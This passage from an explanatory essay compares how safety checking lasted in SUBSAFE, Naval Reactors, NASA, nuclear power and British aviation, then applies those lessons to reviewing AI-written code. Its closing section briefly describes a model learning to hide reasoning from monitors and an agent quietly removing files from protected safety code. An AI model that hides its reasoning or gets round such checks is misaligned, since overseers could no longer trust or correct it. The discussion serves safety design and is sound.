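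The effect of having the Navy as the only customer is harder to assess because both programs have always had that arrangement. Leveson counts about 40,000 people working in the submarine safety program, a large share of them for private contractors. Those companies want to make money, but they can't win Navy business by offering a submarine without the required evidence. Leveson thinks most of SUBSAFE's important features could work in commercial companies, but this is harder to believe because neither program has ever faced a competitor.

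### The destroyers based in Japan

In June and August 2017, two Navy destroyers based in Japan, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Their crews were supposed to hold certifications showing that they had trained for tasks such as seamanship and air warfare, but many of these certifications had lapsed.

John Pendleton of the Government Accountability Office testified to Congress in *Navy Readiness* (2017) that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications, or about a quarter of the total, had been out of date for at least five months. Eight of the eleven ships had expired seamanship certifications, according to USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017).

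Gant News reports that 15 of Fitzgerald's 22 certifications and seven of McCain's had expired. McCain's crew was 28 months late renewing its cruise missile qualification. The figures look worse in the press reports cited in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-733*, which counted only key mission areas and found all ten certifications expired on Fitzgerald and six of ten on McCain.

The Navy's readiness manual still required ships based overseas to keep their training at the highest level, because they might have to act at any time. The records were good enough for investigators to count the lapses to the month. But a ship whose certification expired could still sail. Fitzgerald went to sea with 15 expired certifications in the same year that Boise lost its permission to dive and stayed in port.

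Destroyers based in the United States are a closer comparison because they belonged to the same surface fleet. Navy officials told the investigators that, with few exceptions, those crews completed all their certifications before deploying. The Navy planned 26% of their time for training. It planned no training time for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, allotting 67% of their time to deployment and the rest to maintenance. Crews there had to train "on the margins", meaning while under way or between trips.

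A crew in the United States had a deadline for earning its certifications and time to meet it, but a ship in Japan counted as permanently deployed, so that deadline never came. This supports the idea that checking lasts when an expired certificate stops the ship, but the schedule must also leave time to renew the certificate. Otherwise commanders must choose between losing the use of the ship and ignoring the rule, with great pressure to ignore it.

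The investigators had warned the Navy in May 2015 that these ships had no dedicated training time. The Defense Department accepted their recommendation to change the schedules, but in August 2017 the new schedules for the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan were still under review. Admiral John Richardson had by then moved from Naval Reactors to become Chief of Naval Operations. According to Professional Mariner, he announced a new command to oversee training in the region because the findings indicated a pattern of waived requirements. Apparently nobody in the fleet had both the job and the power to refuse those waivers.

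The surface fleet failed to keep its checks going even though it had some of the features thought to have helped SUBSAFE. Its ships last for decades, and the Navy is their only customer. Captains live aboard, which gives them a bigger personal stake than going along on a trial would, although the people who filled their schedules did not live aboard.

The space shuttle supports the same conclusion. NASA flew the same vehicles for decades and had no cheaper rival, yet *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

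The evidence from the destroyers has limits. A ship whose crew is late with its cruise missile training is less able to fight but in no immediate danger of sinking, so commanders may have seen many of the lapses as tolerable. The figures also don't show that expired training caused either collision. And the surface fleet lacked several of SUBSAFE's features, including its narrow scope, so only the comparison between the fleet's own ships in Japan and America comes close to isolating one cause.

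### What the theories predict

Leveson explains why checking lasts in terms of control. She, Dulac and their colleagues describe how an organisation that meets a demanding schedule is then expected to meet an even more demanding one. Fixing problems also makes people complacent, so managers cut back on safety work. The cut looks harmless because an accident usually takes years to follow. One remedy they suggest is to protect the standards from schedule and budget pressure by having outsiders enforce them.

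On this theory, checking should last where it is enforced by someone who isn't responsible for meeting the schedule and who soon learns when checking lapses. The lapses in Japan fit well, and so does SUBSAFE's complacency before anyone audited the yards and headquarters. Naval Reactors fits less well, because its director has deadlines of his own. His legal protection and long term in office probably do the same job as an outside enforcer, but a theory that fits both arrangements doesn't help much in choosing between them.

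Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts put more weight on culture. They studied "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have few accidents for such dangerous work. According to Dulac and colleagues' summary, these researchers credit agreement that safety is important, constant learning, backups for people and equipment, and training that lets junior staff act in a crisis. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender extended the idea to nuclear submarines in 1995, arguing that a strong shared culture supported the formal chain of command.

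If they are right, checking should last as long as the culture does, however the organisation is structured. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors are structured very differently but have similar habits, which counts in favour of this view. But it is hard to identify a good culture except by its results. Before 2014, for example, a visitor to Naval Reactors' training site in Charleston would probably have described its culture as excellent.

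Dulac and colleagues criticise this school because Roberts would call an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. A navy could meet this low standard even if it lost one submarine every three years, the American loss rate before SUBSAFE. If it had 100 submarines and each dived 100 times a year, it would complete 30,000 dives in those three years.

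They also argue that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather without losing much. They say the Navy can keep a nuclear submarine in port for the same reason, as it did with Boise.

Another complaint is that the school confuses reliability with safety. Both *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) and *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) make it. People can reliably do the wrong thing, such as giving brazed joints a pressure test that weak ones can pass. This is a serious objection when explaining why submarines don't sink, but it matters less when explaining why people keep checking, because doing a required check year after year is a form of reliability.

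Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. After Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees and where problems spread quickly. Extra safety equipment can make such systems worse. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

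Perrow's theory predicts that checking will eventually fail to prevent an accident, even if people keep it up. Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers can also make a system simpler or slower to go wrong. Naval Reactors does some of this. NASA describes its plants as largely self-regulating and says they give operators time to respond. The clean record is weak evidence against Perrow, because the Navy's engineers have tried to avoid building the kind of system he warned about.

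Scott Sagan's doubts bear more directly on whether the checking lasted. He studied close calls with American nuclear weapons and argued that luck, and organisations' reluctance to reveal their mistakes, had made the record look better than it was. If the same applies to submarines, people who see the files should find lapses that the public never heard about. The steel tests in Tacoma are an example, although even the Navy didn't know about those. The congressional investigation of Naval Reactors' laboratories is evidence against such hidden lapses.

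### The decades since Rickover

Rickover ran Naval Reactors for 34 years, and by 2026 the program had lasted another 44 without him. He also influenced SUBSAFE, though it never depended on his staying in charge. Leveson says that after Thresher sank, Rickover ordered his staff to design the program. Callaghan describes a less direct role, in which he persuaded Congress that his methods were the model.

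This is good evidence that checking can outlast its founder, but his influence continued after 1982 because he had interviewed every officer who entered the program. A 22-year-old he accepted in 1981 would have been 45 in 2004, about the right age to command a ship or hold a senior staff job, and would be 67 in 2026. So people he didn't choose have held nearly all the senior posts for only ten or twenty years.

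The executive order that preserved Rickover's arrangement probably mattered as much as his protégés did. He was probably essential to creating Naval Reactors' system, and may have been essential to getting it written into law, but the system doesn't seem to need someone like him to run it.

### The problem with studying survivors

People study SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors because the programs lasted. Leveson warns in *Safety-III* that "we cannot learn only from success", because success makes people confident in whatever they happened to be doing. She was more hopeful in her earlier chapter on SUBSAFE about what a successful program could teach. The two positions are compatible only if researchers also study programs that failed.

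Suppose 100 organisations set up strict checking programs and each program has a 4% chance of collapsing in any year, purely at random. After 60 years, about nine programs would be left. Researchers could still find features to admire in those nine, even though only luck had kept them going.

Finding a feature in both programs is limited evidence that it explains why the checking lasted. If half of all safety programs had each of the ten candidate features, any two programs would share two or three of them by chance. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors share about six, but they are far from independent. They belong to the same Navy, work on the same submarines in the same shipyards, and both owe something to Rickover. Two of the shared features, long-lived technology and a single customer, come with building warships.

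### How well the evidence supports each feature

In the table, "well supported" means that both common sense and a comparison back the feature. "Plausible" means there is good reason to think the feature helps, but the comparisons are mixed or weak. "Unproven" means there is little evidence for the feature beyond its presence in a program that lasted.

| Feature | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors | Surface ships in Japan, 2017 | Rating |
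|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing certificate or approval stops the ship | Yes | Yes | No | Well supported |
| Requirements kept apart from the deadline | Yes | No | Apparently not | Plausible |
| Separate checking office | Since 1985 | No | Apparently not | Plausible |
| Few hazards covered | Yes | No | No | Plausible |
| Legal protection and long term in office | No | Yes | No | Plausible |
| Regular training on past disasters | Yes, mainly Thresher | Yes, other organisations' accidents | Unclear | Plausible |
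| Evidence kept for life | Yes | Largely | Unclear, but the lapses were on record | Unproven |
| Decision-makers go on trials | Yes | Yes, under Rickover | Captains lived aboard | Unproven |
| Long-lived technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| One customer and no cheaper rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unproven |

An unproven feature may still be essential. The ships in Japan show that having a single customer isn't enough to sustain checking, but no case here shows checking lasting without one. Checking lasted in only two programs, both in the same navy, so even the top rating is provisional. A third success would be less informative than a program that had the power to stop its ships and time set aside for checks, but still let the checking lapse.

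## What happened when other organisations copied these programs?

Studying programs that lasted can only suggest which features matter, but seeing what happened when other organisations copied those features is closer to a test. NASA, American nuclear power companies, the Department of Energy and Britain's Ministry of Defence all adopted arrangements like the Navy's, each after an accident. Admiral Bowman doubted that partial copies would work. Testifying to Congress after NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, he repeated Rickover's warning that each element of his program depended on all the others.

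### NASA compares itself with the Navy

NASA began studying the submarine programs in August 2002, before the Columbia accident. Its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had been Secretary of the Navy and had seen the submarine force stay safe while its budget shrank. In the first report, which came out on 20 December 2002, NASA was fairly candid about the differences between its own programs and the Navy's.

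NASA's program managers, unlike the Navy's, had full authority over technical requirements and could negotiate them while a program was taking shape. NASA traced a component's history in detail after something had gone wrong, but did not routinely do these "vertical audits" before a launch. Its safety offices advised projects, worked on them and independently checked them, and these jobs sometimes conflicted. NASA had not made the Challenger disaster part of any formal course, although the Navy had.

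The NASA team suggested creating a separately funded office to check compliance, like the one at NAVSEA, but wrote that a central technical authority over requirements "may not be practical" for NASA. It also said its suggestions did not mean that NASA's existing safety processes were inadequate. The space shuttle Columbia broke up 43 days later, killing all seven people aboard.

The exchange stopped until mid-April. In a report that July, NASA described its own approach more bluntly. The agency set "requirement goals", many of which it expected to miss, and program managers signed waivers for the shortfalls. The court of inquiry had criticised a similar practice at Portsmouth in 1963. Columbia's loss began with one of these missed goals. The shuttle's fuel tank was not supposed to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it had shed foam on about 80% of the 79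 flights with usable pictures. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam broke open the wing.

NASA had a reasonable excuse for some of its waivers. The Navy knew from decades of experience which requirements were achievable, while the shuttle had flown only 113 times. A spacecraft also has to be light, so its engineers can't add as much spare strength as submarine engineers can. But when a program has thousands of waivers, it is hard to tell a harmless one from one that will destroy the vehicle.

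The July report also compared how decisions were made. The shuttle program manager chaired a board that included the directors of engineering, safety, mission operations and flight crews. They could advise him and appeal to the head of their NASA centre if he ignored them, but none could stop him. NASA's team outlined two alternatives. In one, any member could refuse to agree and take the dispute higher. In the other, the program manager, an independent engineer and an independent safety official would each have a veto.

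The team saw a drawback in adding vetoes. A manager who needs two other people's permission is less clearly to blame for the result, so responsibility for safety moves up to whoever can overrule all three. The drawback is greater if that person is too busy to understand the dispute. Naval Reactors avoids this problem by having a director who is technically trained and has few other duties, which NASA's administrator could hardly imitate.

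### The independent authority that NASA set up and reorganised

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia board presented SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models and told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA was to fund the authority from headquarters and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule.

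NASA followed much of this advice. A July organisation chart from NASA (2004) lists an Independent Technical Authority among the headquarters offices. The chief engineer delegated his authority to experts called technical warrant holders. Some covered a system, such as the orbiter or its propulsion, and others an engineering discipline across the agency. They could approve or refuse departures from requirements in their area. They did not report to program managers, and a central fund paid for their time, so a manager could not punish a difficult engineer by cutting his funding.

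NASA's warrant holders still had a weaker position than SUBSAFE's engineers, who had a permanent organisation behind them and forty years of practice in saying no. A warrant holder had the same authority as a program manager only on questions of human safety, and headquarters decided if the two disagreed. The warrant holders were also scattered around NASA and relied on informal networks of "trusted agents" for much of their information.

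An MIT team modelled the risks of NASA's new structure. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, by Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, uses system dynamics to study both the causes of the Columbia accident and the reform meant to prevent another. Such a model can show how a safety office might gain or lose influence over the years, but NASA did not keep the new structure long enough to see which would happen.

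Michael Griffin became NASA administrator in April 2005, and the shuttle flew again that July. By early 2006 he had moved technical authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centres, and NASA had dropped "independent" from the authority's name. Griffin kept part of the separation between engineers and program managers. Program managers still could not change the critical requirements for safe operation, and the two groups reported to the administrator through different chains. Before a flight, the engineers certified that those requirements were good enough, the program manager certified that he had met them, and the safety office certified that he had complied.

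There was a good argument for this change. The centres' engineering departments already had the experts, and when a department is responsible for a requirement, someone still looks after it when one warrant holder retires. But the change also gave authority to engineers who were working on the projects. An engineer who has spent two years helping a project meet its deadline may find it hard to refuse a waiver it needs to finish.

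The shuttle's later record is too short to show which arrangement was better. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss before it retired in 2011, but NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67%.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persisted. Boeing's Starliner had trouble on its first crewed flight in June 2024, and NASA brought the two astronauts home on a different spacecraft in March 2025. An internal review and NASA's safety advisory panel both criticised how managers made decisions during that flight, and in February 2026 NASA replaced the heads of space operations and of the commercial crew program, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*.

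The panel can advise NASA and Congress but can't stop a launch. Its annual report for 2025 named technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges, according to NASA. The report set out four principles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and steady support from leaders. The Columbia board had asked for that independence in 2003. The panel also warned that budget cuts would shrink NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960 while NASA was buying more of its spaceflight as a service from companies, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

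In May 2026 NASA reorganised again and made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well. It said this would protect the "continuity and autonomy" of engineering decisions (NASA, 2026). The directorates that run the missions now report to the administrator instead of Kshatriya, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026), so on paper the chief engineer does not manage the people with the deadlines, even though he is also the agency's top civil servant. The heads of the centres still report to him. It is too early to say whether he will have time for both jobs, or how often he will refuse requests from mission managers.

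### Nuclear power companies inspect each other

NASA and the Navy are both government bodies with one owner, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better guide to whether private companies can sustain this kind of checking. American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. Many of the people he hired had also served in the nuclear navy.

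The public did not distinguish carefully between one company's reactors and another's, so a second meltdown anywhere could have closed the whole industry. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk. Since 1975, federal law had also made every reactor owner liable for part of the damage if a major accident at any plant exceeded that plant's ordinary insurance.

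An INPO evaluation works roughly as follows:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends around two weeks at the plant.
2. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, interviews them and reads the plant's records.
3. It compares what it finds with the best practice in the industry, which is a higher standard than the legal minimum.
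4. It presents its findings to the company's chief executive, who has to respond with a plan for fixing the problems.
5. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but Rees describes a yearly meeting at which its president showed them to the assembled chief executives, company by company. This put pressure on the one person at each company who could overrule a plant manager's budget. A chief executive with a bad plant had to face the other executives, who had a reason to press him because an accident at his plant would hurt their companies too.

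Besides embarrassment, the companies faced pressure from their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure their plants, so a company that left INPO would have to find another insurer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs both. It licenses reactors, stations its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. Rees thinks INPO would be much weaker without it, and his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports this view. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and shut the plant. INPO's president then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and its two top executives left in early 1988.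 INPO had apparently understood the problem before the Commission did, but the company took it seriously only after the shutdown.

Plants did improve. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration. By the industry's count, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO wasn't responsible for all of this. The Commission imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, the companies gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. There was no group of American plants outside INPO for comparison.

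Companies also had a financial reason to cooperate, because a plant can't sell electricity while it's shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales for each day offline. Much of what INPO wanted, such as well-trained operators and reliable equipment, therefore paid for itself. Companies have less financial reason to run a test that finds only rare, catastrophic faults, since they pay for it every year and will probably never see the benefit.

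This progress seems to have survived competition. From the late 1990s, some states opened their electricity markets, and nearly half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared their safety records with those of reactors that stayed under price regulation. She found no sign that safety got worse, and some measures seemed to improve. This is probably the best evidence that profit-seeking companies can keep up expensive checking. But these companies had a strong regulator and a mature technology, and none could win customers by skipping its INPO evaluation.

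The system also had a serious failure. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the coolant. The corrosion had been growing for years, during which INPO had evaluated the plant several times. The Commission had suspected cracks at plants of this type and drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until mid-February 2002. The Commission's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The company later admitted that its employees had misled the Commission about earlier inspections, and paid $28 million.

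So every layer of checking failed at once. Davis-Besse misreported its inspections, its peers missed the damage, and the Commission, which wanted an inspection, let the plant run for about six more weeks first. A Navy official at least has to see the inspection records before certifying a submarine.

### The Energy Department borrows from Naval Reactors

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Davis-Besse and Columbia both worried the Board. The department was then planning to give its contractors more freedom and less supervision. In 2003 the Board held public hearings on how other organisations managed dangerous work, and invited Naval Reactors.

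Thomas Beckett, the deputy director of Naval Reactors, warned that his program's lessons might not transfer to an organisation with a different mission, culture, leadership and experience. He and Storm Kauffman, who ran reactor safety, then described some habits that would be hard to put in a regulation. Everyone at headquarters wore civilian clothes, so that a captain couldn't use rank to win an argument with an ensign who knew more about metals. They usually refused requests for waivers. If a waiver seemed justified, they took this as a sign that they had written the requirement too narrowly, and more often changed the requirement than granted the waiver.

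A waiver solves one project's problem but leaves the bad rule in place for the next project, which will want a waiver too. Changing the rule forces its owner to decide whether the looser version is safe for everyone. NASA had instead kept its rules strict and excused people from them. But a policy of changing rules could also hide a gradual weakening, because a program that always rewrites its requirements to fit will have no waivers to count.

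The Board's chairman, John Conway, called the director's eight-year term one of the essential requirements. In May 2004 the Board recommended that the department set up a central technical authority for nuclear safety, staff it with enough experts, and stop handing responsibilities to its field offices until they had shown they could carry them out. The department accepted the recommendation in July. It named very senior officials as central technical authorities, gave each a small staff of nuclear safety experts, and required their agreement for any exemption from a nuclear safety requirement.

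These officials also ran the programs, so each was responsible for both safety and production, as Rickover was. In this respect the department had copied Naval Reactors more than SUBSAFE. But the officials were political appointees who typically stayed a few years and had many other duties to attend to. They lacked the long tenure and technical career that make the combination tolerable.

The results were mixed. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the department's underground repository in New Mexico because workers had packed it with an organic absorbent that reacted with the waste. About 20 people received small doses of radiation, and the repository stopped accepting waste for nearly three years. Department investigators called the release preventable and blamed poor oversight by the local office and headquarters, which the 2004 recommendation had been meant to improve.

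The Board itself has survived, but in May 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the Board's access to its sites and staff. The Board objected, and at the end of 2019 Congress strengthened the Board's legal right of access. The Board can't make the department follow its recommendations, but the energy secretary has to answer them publicly, and the department couldn't abolish the Board or deny it access without Congress. NASA's technical authority had no such protection, and a new administrator reorganised it within a year.

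### Britain after the Nimrod crash

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in a compartment with no fire protection. Only a few years earlier, engineers had assessed the fire risk in that compartment as part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

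Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review for the government, examined that safety case at length in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the work was treated as complete. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Portsmouth's managers had trusted Thresher's joints for much the same reason. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, including a target to reduce military logistics costs by 20%, for distracting people from whether aircraft were fit to fly.

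A safety case is easier to abuse than a SUBSAFE file, because its author is trying to reach a conclusion. A reviewer can see when a pressure-test form is missing, but has to think of a hazard himself to notice that an argument omits it. However, a safety case can cover dangers that nobody has yet written a requirement for. An honest author would have found the hot pipe, which might have passed a check against existing requirements.

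Britain's reforms resemble SUBSAFE, though the clearest link between them is indirect, through NASA. Haddon-Cave compared the Nimrod and Columbia losses in detail, and the Columbia board had studied the Navy. He recommended a single regulator, separate from the people who buy and fly aircraft, and in April 2010 the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority. It writes the rules, audits compliance and can withhold approval. The new system also made named senior officers personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. This is closer to Rickover's idea of responsibility than to SUBSAFE's practice of dividing it.

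The rule was tested in April 2014, when the Air Force grounded its nearly 150 air cadet gliders because it could no longer be confident they were airworthy. Most stayed on the ground for years, and in March 2016 ministers announced that they would keep a much smaller fleet. Thousands of teenagers missed the chance to fly. As with USS Boise, doubtful evidence was enough to stop operations, even without an accident. Gliders are much easier to do without than submarines, however, so the grounding shows that the Air Force followed the rule, but not how much disruption it would accept to do so.

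### What they copied and what they dropped

| Case | What it copied | What it left out or dropped | Outside pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Engineers who own requirements; separate funding | Central pool of warrant holders, within about a year | Columbia board until 2003; afterwards an advisory panel | Authority moved into the centres; panel still worried in 2026 |
| Nuclear power companies | Audits with visiting experts; training; naval staff and habits | A veto for the auditors; open results | Regulator, insurer and other companies | Lasted over 45 years; plants improved; missed Davis-Besse |
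| Department of Energy | Central authority over exemptions; expert staff | Long terms; full-time attention to safety | Board protected by Congress | Weak headquarters oversight in 2014 |
| British military aviation | Independent regulator; named people responsible | Narrow scope; long terms | Regulator outside the chain of command, but inside the ministry | Grounded gliders in 2014 |

Audits, training and new job titles were easy to copy because they cost relatively little and managers with deadlines can tolerate them. None of the four organisations gave anyone a guaranteed eight-year term, perhaps because that takes power from every future minister, administrator or chief executive. NASA gave up its separate group of engineers soon after the shuttle was flying again. People still remembered Columbia vividly, but the board that had demanded the group no longer existed.

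INPO lasted longest, even though its members were private companies and only the regulator had the power to shut a plant. This supports the idea that checking lasts when a failed check can stop the work. It also suggests that the auditor and the person with the power to stop the work can belong to different organisations. Davis-Besse shows that this power is of little use if the person who holds it worries too much about the cost of using it.

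Legal protection also looks more important in light of NASA's experience than it did in the comparison between SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors. SUBSAFE has managed without a law of its own, but its technical authority had decades to become normal before anyone tried to reorganise it. A new safety office has no such history, and in its first few years the person who created it, or their successor, can usually abolish it.

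These four cases aren't independent of one another. People from the nuclear navy started INPO and advised the Energy Department, and the Columbia report influenced both the department's reform and Britain's. All four also began after an accident or a near-disaster, when managers who would normally have resisted found it hard to object.

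## Could SUBSAFE's rules of evidence be applied to AI-written code and research?

NASA and the others that copied the Navy were mostly checking work done by people. At AI companies, models now write much of the software, including software that trains and tests new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Most programmers use AI for much less of their code. A study in Science found that AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions that Americans put on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (cited in Fortune, 2026).

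The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But someone still has to check the extra code, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it.

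The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests, roughly 65 instead of 39, but couldn't keep up with the growth in the total.

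About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, both before and after. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or just clicked a button, just as Robert Ruks's signatures at Newport News didn't show whether he had checked the work.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they point out that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to whether the code will be easy to maintain. The company also sells customer-support software, whose users are likely to complain when it breaks, whereas the main sign of a broken test for dangerous behaviour may be that an alarm doesn't go off.

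Newer research also suggests that reviewers are struggling. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI reviewers helped with quality and speed, but those who used them had no less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that people must not review the code at all. It is less clear whether each AI-written change takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of human review. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

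### Which code would go inside the boundary

SUBSAFE is affordable partly because it leaves out most of the submarine. An AI company could similarly apply strict rules only to code whose failure could be severe, and let automated reviewers handle most of the rest. The obvious candidates are:

- training objectives, meaning the code and data that determine which behaviour training rewards
- evaluation code, which tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour
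- monitoring, which watches what models do and alerts people
- access permissions, which limit what a model can reach or change

The controls for stopping a training run and going back to an earlier version belong there too, for the same reason that SUBSAFE covers the emergency blow system.

Suppose an AI agent tidies up the code that sends a model's answers to a grader, a program that scores them during training. The new version accidentally sends the model's chain of thought too, the reasoning it writes out before answering. All the tests pass and training continues. But the grader may now reward reasoning that looks good, which could teach the model to leave out reasoning that its monitors need to see. This case is invented, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have found that graders had access to chains of thought in some of their training runs. OpenAI found no clear sign that its models had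 become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out subtler effects.

Drawing a boundary is harder for software than for a submarine, because hundreds of programs may share one piece of code, whereas a valve connects to only a few pipes. A change to a shared library for formatting text could alter what the grader sees, though nobody thinks of that library as safety code. Programmers have tools to trace many of these connections, but a company that included everything connected to the grader might end up with most of its code inside the boundary. The list of what is inside also needs protection, or an agent or a hurried engineer could remove a file from it and then change that file freely.

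### Evidence and re-entry control

A file for the grader change, like the valve's, would contain the instruction the agent received, the exact code before and after, the version of the model that wrote the change, and a transcript of the agent's actions. It would also contain the test results, recorded by a system the agent couldn't alter, and the names of the people who authorised and reviewed the change. The agent's assurance that the change is safe would not count as evidence, just as a fitter's memory of a pressure test does not.

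Software is easier to check than steel in some ways. Anyone with access can rerun a software test on an identical copy, often with little effort. If the Navy could have retested the Tacoma foundry's steel that easily, it would probably have caught the false results much sooner. Engineers can also compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, to see whether the file has changed since its review. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

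A company could automate much of re-entry control. The agent could not open the grader's code until a named person authorised the job, and a second person would have to review the result before the job could be closed. The training system would then compare the grader's hash with the certified one and would not start if they differed. A submarine can still dive with a form missing, so in this respect software could enforce the rule more reliably than the Navy does, although someone would still control the enforcement system's settings.

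AI-run research needs a different kind of file because it produces claims. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

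A SUBSAFE-style file for this project would include every experiment, so a reader could see whether the agents had tried hundreds of methods and reported only the luckiest. It would also let someone else rerun the best experiment. But the file couldn't show that the method works on a larger model unless someone had tried it on one.

### Following one record to the end

A vertical audit might start with the grader from the latest training run. The auditor would check that the certified version was the one that ran, find out who reviewed it and what they knew about graders, and score a few of the model's answers by hand to see whether the grader's scores made sense. A person has to be able to do this without relying on a model's summary. An agent can produce thousands of pages of transcript, so the file needs to be organised well enough for someone to find the decisions that mattered.

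A fault in AI-written work can usually be traced only as far as the model that produced it. A metallurgist can often trace a weak casting to a bad batch of steel, but if a model deceives a user, researchers generally can't trace that behaviour through the model's billions of numbers to the training examples that caused it.

OpenAI has agreed to something that resembles a vertical audit by outsiders. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and can talk to the researchers responsible. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. They will look at whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' safeguards,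 and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

### What the boundary costs

Suppose a company's models write 10,000 changes a month, 3% of them fall inside the boundary, and a person needs two hours to review each one. That makes 300 changes and 600 hours. If one person can do 100 hours of careful reviewing a month, the company needs six reviewers. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the boundary:

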